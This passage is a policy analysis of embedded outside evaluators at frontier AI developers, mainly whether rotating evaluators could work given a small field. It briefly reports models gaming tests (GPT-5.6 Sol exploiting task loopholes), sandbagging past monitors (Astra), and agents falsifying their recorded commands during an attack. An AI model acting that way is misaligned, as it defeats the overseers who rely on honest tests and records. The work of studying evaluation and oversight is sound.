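The last of these took about 28 person-weeks, nine times as many as the first. METR took part in all four, so it has almost all the knowledge outsiders have gained about working inside a frontier developer. Redwood has some of that knowledge too.

### What a newcomer has to acquire

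A new evaluator must first persuade the developer to trust it with secrets. For work inside a company, this can mean background checks, company laptops and an escort. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, both researchers had an escort on site and used devices that "never left the premises". Charnock and colleagues point out that many of these steps overlap with those for any new employee. This part of the learning should therefore take little effort once a developer has a routine for it.

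The contract is harder. It has to settle what the evaluator may see, what it may publish, and whether the developer can sue over tests within the agreed scope. The terms have varied a lot:

- **Four developers, February and March.** METR reviewed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could not veto the report, but each could redact its own information or leave silently before approving the release of any of it.
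- **OpenAI, summer.** METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.
- **Anthropic, autumn.** The company could redact any non-public information. METR could say that it had done so, and whether the conclusions depended on what was missing.

An established evaluator can start negotiating from the terms it won last time. METR called the end of the companies' veto "a meaningful improvement over previous arrangements". A newcomer might have to accept worse terms, though the contract templates that Charnock and colleagues suggest would reduce this disadvantage.

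Evaluators also need tests. METR's best-known set contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses it to estimate how long a task can be before a model completes it only half the time. A competitor would have to write similar tasks and time people doing them, which is slow and expensive.

But an evaluator's tests can lose their value quickly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in METR's tasks more than any public model METR had evaluated. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted those attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and it considered neither figure robust. A new evaluator would not have had METR's tests, but even METR could not get a reliable answer from them.

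Drawing out a model's full ability is a separate skill. If a model completes a dangerous task in one attempt out of five, an evaluator who allows a single attempt will probably see it fail. In ten independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which matters if an attacker can keep trying. Small changes in the wording of a request or in the tools a model may use can also change the result. Some models can also hide what they can do. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted, can deliberately underperform in ways that escape monitors built to catch this. An inexperienced evaluator may therefore report that a model is safe when the test was too weak.

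Knowledge of the developer's systems is the hardest kind for a new evaluator to bring from elsewhere. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and results differ from what they had done. An evaluator who trusted the records would have misunderstood parts of the attack.

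Interpreting even a simple score can require knowledge of a company's history. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' models. To tell which explanation is right, an evaluator would need to know how the company had produced its old scores.

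Evaluators also carry knowledge from one job to the next. Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that some of this evidence had reached METR through other collaborations. A newcomer reviewing the same report would have had to ask for that evidence and might not have known it existed.

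### How fast the knowledge goes out of date

Nobody has measured these learning costs, but the earlier formula shows why the length of an assessment matters. Suppose a new evaluator starts a quarter below its full rate of detection and needs four weeks to catch up. For the assessment lengths in the table, its average shortfall would be about 21% over six working days, 16% over three weeks and 5% over eleven weeks. Over a year, it would be about 1%. The evaluator would still be learning when the two shorter assessments ended.

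The four-week figure is invented, and the true figure could be several times longer. Audit firms and companies told GAO that a new auditor needs two to three years to know a large company well. An AI evaluator who examines one monitoring system has less to learn than an auditor of a multinational, but the system may change during the evaluation. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring during the summer pilot, so the evaluators' findings apply to the system as it stood on or before 21 July, the day the evaluators began.

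This also weakens the advantage of a returning evaluator. If a tenth of what it knows about a developer goes out of date each month, it still has 53% of that knowledge after six months away and 28% after a year, which narrows its lead over a new evaluator. Replacing an evaluator that works inside the company all the time would lose much more knowledge than replacing one that visits occasionally, because the permanent evaluator would have kept up with the changes.

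### Pressure through access and payment

The best evidence that dependence on access affects evaluators comes from METR's own account. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to offer them a silent exit and its reluctance to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim does not amount to hiding a danger.

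Anthropic's treatment of METR is evidence against the inference that a developer would shut out an evaluator over a bad report. In May, METR (2026) said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Its criticisms included the small sample and the wording of a staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR its longest period of access yet. In November, METR disagreed again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

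Anthropic used its power over what METR could publish to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may be right, but readers have to trust both him and METR. Evaluators also differ in how much they need official access. Buck writes that Redwood could survive without it.

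Payment raises a more familiar problem. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for assessing risks, although developers give it access to their models and free tokens to use them. This can be worth a lot of money. The analysis of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI.

Anthropic does pay its other evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore has an interest in Anthropic's commercial success as well as in keeping the evaluation contract.

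On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the first condition because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. There is no sign that its payment depends on its findings or that it has softened any of them.

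### A small world

Critics of METR, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address concerns about personal ties. The critics have not pointed to any METR finding that these ties changed.

The field is small. Staff of METR and Apollo Research helped Brundage write his proposal for AI audits, which their own organizations might carry out. Charnock and colleagues thank David Rein, the METR researcher who attacked Anthropic's monitors in March, for comments on their paper about embedded assessments. This overlap is normal in a new field, where few people have relevant experience. But an evaluator may find it harder to criticize a developer's staff if they are friends, former colleagues or people who will comment on its next draft.

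Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may go easy on it, and those who leave for a rival may take the developer's secrets with them. CNA reports that AI companies are concerned about the second risk. Charnock and colleagues discuss the first and suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators may join a developer they have assessed, but they cite no case of an AI evaluator who softened a finding to get a job. They also warn that excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would leave too few experts.

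### The promises of September and the demand from Illinois

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators permanently. They would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, although Nadella warned against leaving oversight to a few organizations.

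Anthropic moved first, publishing *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) six days after Amodei's commitment. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The deal is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks, and Accenture plans to work for other developers.

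Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own money. METR's November report did not come from that arrangement, since McCandlish says the work began well before Amodei's commitment and is separate from it. The report is also separate from METR's investigation of hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* One non-profit, METR, has thus reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, attacked its monitors, measured its progress and investigated its accidents.

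All these arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois requires one kind of outside check. Its SB 315 (2026), quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to using qualified external evaluators.

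If a developer's framework promises a biological test before every release, a compliance auditor can look for proof that the test took place without repeating it. Accounting and consulting firms know how to do this, so the law could bring new organizations into the field. But an auditor who cannot tell a good biological test from a bad one can confirm only that a test took place. The law also creates a yearly appointment that a developer can give to the same firm again, and DeAngelo expected auditors in that situation to have income to protect.

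The Illinois audits may not need many people. If five developers each needed six people for three months, the audits would take 7.5 person-years of work annually. Continuous embedded assessment would take far more. Charnock and colleagues recommend covering at least three areas: monitoring of internal agents, limits on what those agents can do, and whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. If each area needed 2.5 full-time people, as METR's autumn assessment did, assessing five developers would take about 38. Assessing biological and cyber risks would take more people still, and many of those who could do the work already test models before release.

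Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The two companies plan to invest a total of at least $400 million a year. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year including computing power (an invented figure), that would pay for 800 people. Training them will take longer than hiring them, and the people best able to teach them are already in demand.

### No measurements of tenure

No study appears to have measured how an AI evaluator's tenure affects its findings. Charnock and colleagues expect long relationships to threaten independence and new evaluators to need time to learn, but they base this on reasoning and on rules from other industries. Little data exists so far because the embedded assessments go back only to March 2026. METR took part in every one described here, so nobody can separate the effect of its experience from the skill of its staff.

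Researchers could plant known flaws in a copy of a monitoring system and give it to evaluators who know the developer and to others who do not. If the first group found 16 of 20 flaws and the second found 12, the difference would directly measure how much new evaluators miss because they don't know the developer. This would be a fairer test than counting the weaknesses evaluators find on each visit, because developers repair what evaluators report, so a second visit may turn up less even if the evaluator is as sharp as before. The test would not show whether the experienced group had become more reluctant to report what it found. That would require comparing evaluators' private reports with what they publish, and developers currently control much of what outsiders can see of either.

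## Whether rotation can work with a handful of AI evaluators

Researchers have begun to suggest rotation for AI testing, although there are no measurements of how tenure affects AI evaluators. Whether rotation could work depends on how many competent evaluators there are, how long each may stay and what has to change.

### Existing rules and proposals

Charnock and colleagues list rotation among several ways to protect evaluators' independence. They suggest that evaluators could change between successive reviews, which would reduce familiarity and make it harder for a developer to win them over. They note that rotation would also interrupt continuity, require new evaluators to learn what their predecessors already knew, and require spare evaluators. Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, they suggest that staff of the same evaluation organization who do not work inside the developer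 should review the findings from time to time.

Their main recommendation, that assessments run continuously, makes rotation harder to apply because it leaves no break between reviews at which to change evaluators. A rule would need another trigger, such as a fixed date. The fallback also has a practical problem, which the summer pilot at OpenAI illustrates. The evaluators' devices never left the premises. Under such terms, colleagues elsewhere could see only what the embedded team was free to take out of the building, and would have to go on site to check the rest. Reviewers who keep their distance from the developer may still be worth having. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on the design of AI audits, cites a study in which credit-rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients.

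In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recommend rotation for a new kind of audit. Their concern is that staff at the leading developers, where AI already writes most of the code, approve work they do not understand. An auditor would choose an experiment or a system change and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they failed, work on it would stop until they had corrected the failure. The auditors would need long engagements and time to settle in, but new people should also audit each team periodically.

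Such an audit resembles an oral exam, and the result depends on how the auditor judges people they may meet every day. Familiarity is therefore a greater danger than in a test scored by a computer, but it is also easier to reduce, and doing so doesn't require a second organization. An auditor who has spent a year questioning the staff who prepare training data could move to the staff who build the monitors, and would keep most of what they had learned about the company.

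In their main discussion of AI auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues call for public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on consulting, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, but not a limit on tenure. The clauses that Charnock and colleagues quote from the Illinois audit law and the EU's code of practice don't limit tenure either.

Rotation is also uncommon in other fields. *Outsider Oversight* compares 13 audit schemes, and only two require auditors to rotate: the audit of listed companies' accounts and California's checks on reported greenhouse gas emissions. In both, the organization under audit chooses and pays its auditor. Seven other schemes with the same arrangement do not require rotation. Neither do the four in which a regulator chooses the auditor, where the auditor is under less pressure from the organization it audits.

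### The ten-year limit for online platforms

The closest existing rule is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly active users to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers their recommendation algorithms, among other things. Article 37 of the final text (Council of the EU, 2022) bars any organization from auditing the same platform under the Act for more than ten consecutive years.

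While the law was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), a non-profit policy group, asked for rotation "every several years". It argued that long cooperation could make auditors less free to reach negative findings. It also wanted an industry-wide fund to pay the auditors, but under the final text each platform pays its own.

Article 37 sets no cooling-off period for a returning auditor and does not require the people who lead the audit to change. Its wording apparently lets an organization serve for ten years, sit out one year and start again. The ten-year count also includes only audits under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how these audits should work, does not exclude firms that have audited the platform's accounts. An auditor may therefore have worked with a platform for 20 years before the count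 begins.

The Digital Services Act's ten-year limit has not yet forced any auditor out. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, the second round of audits, in 2024/25, covered 23 services. An auditor that began with the first round would finish its tenth yearly audit in 2032/33. Until then, the Act cannot provide evidence on how forced rotation affects audits of algorithms.

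Some of its other rules would help a field with few evaluators, with or without a tenure limit. The European Commission lets a platform divide its audit among several organizations, partly to avoid unintended effects on the audit market. Each organization must be independent, but the required expertise can be spread across the group, so a newcomer could take over one part of an audit without mastering the whole. The platform must also send documents and explanations before the work starts, and auditors should draw on earlier audits when they plan their own. Both should help a newcomer learn faster.

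Another rule would make a shortage of evaluators worse if an AI law copied it. An organization may not audit a platform if it has provided related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and these can include private tests of the platform's systems. Under a similar AI rule, an evaluator that had tested models for a developer's internal use would have to wait a year before auditing that developer, so those excluded would include the evaluators with the most relevant knowledge.

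### How many evaluators strict rotation needs

The smallest number of evaluators that can keep a rotation going depends on the tenure limit and the cooling-off period. Suppose a developer needs one evaluator at a time for a particular risk. Each evaluator serves for T years and may return after C years away. If N evaluators take turns, each waits while the other N − 1 serve, which takes (N − 1) × T years. That wait must be at least C years, so

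N ≥ 1 + C/T, rounded up to a whole number.

If evaluators serve for two years and then sit out four, rotation needs three evaluators (1 + 4/2). If they serve for ten years and sit out four, the same calculation gives 1.4, so two are enough.

| Tenure limit | Evaluators needed with one year off | With two years off | With four years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 3 |
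| 5 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A short limit therefore requires many evaluators only when the cooling-off period is much longer than the limit. But the minimum applies separately to each area of risk. With four areas, a two-year limit and a four-year cooling-off period would require 12 specialist evaluators. The 12 organizations in the earlier example, three for each risk, would be just enough.

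With only three evaluators, the minimum under the two-and-four rule, there is no choice of successor. When a term ends, neither the outgoing evaluator nor the one before it may return yet, so the third gets the job however good or bad it is. Each additional evaluator adds one candidate. If each candidate has a 20% chance of being unavailable, perhaps because of a conflict of interest, a fifth of handovers fail when there is one candidate, but only 4% fail when there are two whose problems are unrelated. Five developers, each evaluated in four areas of risk for two-year terms, would have ten handovers a year. Two of those would fail each year with one candidate, compared with one every two and a half years with two.

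The evaluators also need enough staff. Suppose three evaluators can test for the same risk, each can serve two developers at once, and five developers need testing. That gives six places for five developers, and the two-and-four rule can work as follows.

| Years | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Developers 1 and 2 | Developers 3 and 4 | Developer 5 |
| 3–4 | Developer 5 | Developers 1 and 2 | Developers 3 and 4 |
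| 5–6 | Developers 3 and 4 | Developer 5 | Developers 1 and 2 |

In year 7 the cycle starts again, and every evaluator has been away from each returning client for four years.

If evaluator C closes, the other two have only four places for five developers. Hiring more staff would solve that shortage, but every developer would still go without a permitted evaluator for two years out of six. Developer 1, for example, could have A for two years and B for the next two, but A could not return for another two years.

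A lawmaker could allow exceptions, as the EU does when it lets a company keep its auditor for up to two more years. But with so few evaluators, developers might need the exception so often that it became the norm.

A small field also weakens another common safeguard, the limit on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. In other industries, an auditor that earns more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client may count as too dependent on it. An evaluator with two equal clients and no other income earns 50% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. Rotation would change which developers the evaluator depends on, but the evaluator would still depend heavily on two.

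### Terms that are too long or too short

A ten-year limit that started in 2026 would not force a change of evaluator until 2036. It would do little in the next few years to stop evaluators from becoming too familiar with developers or feeling pressure to win reappointment, while the two sides are still settling what outsiders may see and publish.

Limits based on consecutive years also work poorly for engagements that stop and start. METR worked inside Anthropic twice in 2026. If it did no work there in 2027, the count would restart in 2028, even though the people involved might know each other just as well as before. A limit on the total time an evaluator spends with a developer would avoid this.

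A very short limit may end an engagement while the evaluator is still learning. The table applies the earlier learning-loss formula to three guesses of how long learning takes, again assuming that a newcomer starts a quarter below its full detection rate.

| Length of term | Average shortfall if learning takes four weeks | If it takes six months | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.8% | 18.8% | 21.9% |
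| 1 year | 1.0% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 years | 0.5% | 3.1% | 6.3% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

If learning takes four weeks, a developer could change evaluators every year with little loss of detection. If it takes a year, changing them every three months would reduce detection by more than a fifth, and changing them every two years would reduce it by about 6%. The ten-year limit loses very little in any column because it rarely forces a change.

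The formula somewhat overstates the benefit of long terms because it leaves out how quickly knowledge of a developer goes out of date. If this keeps even a long-serving evaluator 5% below its full rate, a newcomer that starts 25% below has only 20 percentage points to make up. When learning takes a year, the extra loss from a two-year term then falls from 6.3% to 5%.

Better reporting could make up for these losses. Suppose an incumbent reports 70% of the problems it finds. With an average shortfall of 6.3%, its successor would have to report about 75% to do as well, and with a shortfall of 21.9%, about 90%. But rotation changes only the evaluator's incentives, not the developer's redaction terms. If the developer redacts one finding in ten, even a newcomer willing to report everything can publish only 90% of its findings.

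### Four designs compared

A rule for AI testing could require replacing the whole evaluation organization, some of its staff at a time, or only the person in charge. Alternatively, a developer could appoint an organization once, for a fixed term that the developer can neither renew nor end early.

| Design | Threat it mainly addresses | Knowledge lost | Who chooses the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
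| Firm rotation | Familiarity, and reappointment pressure near the end | The staff's experience of the developer, and often the old organization's tests | The developer, unless a law or contract gives the choice to someone else |
| Staff rotation with overlapping terms | Familiarity | What the departing people have not passed on | The evaluation organization |
| Rotation of the lead only | The lead's own familiarity | The least in a large team, but most of it in a team of one or two | The evaluation organization |
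| Fixed non-renewable term | Reappointment pressure | The same as under firm rotation, when the term ends | The developer or an outside body |

**Firm rotation** gives a developer that chooses its own evaluators a regular chance to look for a more lenient one. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examined nine auditing systems, mainly in high-risk industries, to see who should audit advanced AI. In its idealized comparison, auditors chosen by the company they audit are lenient because they want to be chosen again. Auditors appointed by a public body also want reappointment, but they have to earn it with good work.

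Firm rotation could also hide a dismissal. After METR criticized Anthropic's February report, Anthropic let it back in for a longer assessment. If Anthropic had shut METR out, outsiders would have noticed and could have asked why. But if a rule had required METR to leave that summer, outsiders could not have inferred anything from its departure. Such a rule would give developers less reason to tolerate a critic for the sake of appearances, at least near the end of the critic's term.

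**A fixed non-renewable term** deals with reappointment pressure more directly. A developer might appoint an evaluator for three years and give up the right to dismiss it except for misconduct. The contract would also have to guarantee access, because otherwise the developer could keep the evaluator but show it nothing important. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work, and that the developer explain any refused request.

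An evaluator with a fixed term would still need another client when the term ends. If five developers hire evaluators, only four possible clients remain, and all of them can read its published reports. It might go easy on its current client to avoid a reputation for being difficult. A fixed term therefore works better if an outside body assigns or pays the evaluator. *Outsider Oversight* cites a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the company they audited.

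**Staff rotation** addresses personal ties but not the organization's need for access. Personal ties seem to matter in other fields. *Outsider Oversight* cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which monitors were more lenient towards suppliers they had inspected before.

Overlapping terms can make rotation less abrupt. Suppose an evaluation organization keeps six people inside a developer and replaces two each year, so each person stays for three years. If newcomers start 25% below their full rate and take a year to reach it, the team is about 8% below its full rate at each change. Replacing all six every three years would give the same average shortfall over time, about 4%, but the whole team would start 25% below. The calculation leaves out that experienced colleagues can teach the two newcomers.

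Stein and colleagues assume that some tests could need up to a dozen auditors for a single threat. If four of the twelve rotate out each year, and each newcomer works alongside a predecessor for three months, the overlap adds one person-year of work annually, or about 8% more staff.

METR's teams at Anthropic have been much smaller. An evaluator that works at two developers could swap its staff between them without hiring anyone. But a developer may not want someone who has just left a rival's offices. If developers insisted on a six-month gap after every two-year posting, each person would spend a fifth of their time between postings, and the evaluator would need a quarter more people. Staff between postings could review their colleagues' findings from outside, which is the check that Charnock and colleagues suggest.

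Rotating only the lead adds little cost in company audits because the lead partner does a small share of the work. But when one researcher carries out an entire AI assessment, replacing the lead means replacing the whole team. Rotating the lead makes more sense for the larger audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, in which a lead auditor coordinates specialist subcontractors and takes responsibility for the conclusions. A new lead organization could then look at the evidence afresh while the biological and cyber specialists stayed. But it would rely heavily on what those specialists told it, and they might be the ones who had grown too close to the developer.

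### The case for changing the organization

New staff usually inherit their organization's methods, while a new organization may bring its own. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited loopholes in METR's tasks, and another METR researcher using the same tasks would probably have had the same trouble. An organization with different tasks might have obtained a usable estimate.

Suppose a monitoring system has 100 flaws and an evaluator's methods can find 80 of them. A second organization that also finds 80%, but has unrelated blind spots, should find 16 of the remaining 20. A new person who uses the first organization's methods might find none of those 20. In practice the two organizations' blind spots would overlap, since evaluators read the same research and often know each other, so the gain would be smaller.

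Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors instead of a few that return repeatedly, partly because it would encourage different methods and make the system less likely to depend on one organization. Embedded assessment now depends on METR, and if METR lost its funding or fell out with a developer, nobody else could fully replace what it knows. A planned handover would pass on some of that knowledge while METR was still there to explain it.

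Rotation could also encourage new evaluators to enter the market. Suppose a new organization must spend $2 million to hire a team and build its tests, and an engagement would earn it $1 million a year above its running costs. Without a tenure limit, it might have a 10% chance of replacing the incumbent and staying for ten years. Its expected income is $1 million, so it does not enter. A five-year limit guarantees an opening. If the newcomer has a 50% chance of winning the engagement for five years, its expected income is $2.5 million and entry is worthwhile.

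A two-year limit would create openings more often, but each engagement would earn only $2 million. With the same 50% chance, the expected income is again $1 million, so the newcomer stays out. It could earn more if it used its tests at several developers or won several terms. Still, a limit that is too short can discourage the investment that critics of incumbents hope to encourage.

Mandatory rotation gives other organizations a reason to learn to evaluate AI models, but it cannot ensure that any of them has learned enough by the date the incumbent must leave. If building a good biosecurity team takes three years and the incumbent's term ends in one, the developer must hire a weak evaluator or ask for an exception. The organizations best able to offer staff at short notice may be large consulting firms with little experience of testing models. In company auditing, when Korea forced companies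 to change auditors, business moved towards the largest firms. In Spain, the largest firms mostly replaced each other.

A developer can also keep its current evaluator and add a second one with different methods. METR and Redwood worked together at OpenAI, so Redwood gained experience there while METR kept its existing experience. Joint work takes more people than using a single evaluator, but if one partner later leaves, the other already knows the developer.

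Other measures can increase the supply of auditors directly. Brundage and colleagues advise policymakers who require audits to monitor whether there are enough auditors, and to consider training programs or help for new entrants if the field becomes too concentrated. They also want auditors to document their methods well enough for another auditor to reproduce the work, which would make any handover easier. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with agreements that allow quick appointments.

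A law could make firm rotation depend on the supply of qualified evaluators. If each evaluator worked with a developer for two years and then sat out for four, rotation might take effect in an area of risk only once four evaluators were qualified. Three would be enough to keep the rotation going, and the fourth would give a choice of successor. If one closed, the other three could continue the rotation without that choice, and could still cover five developers if each took up to two. Because a register of four evaluators might include only one competent tester, an accrediting body would have to count only those that had shown they could do the work, for example by finding flaws planted in a copy of a real system.
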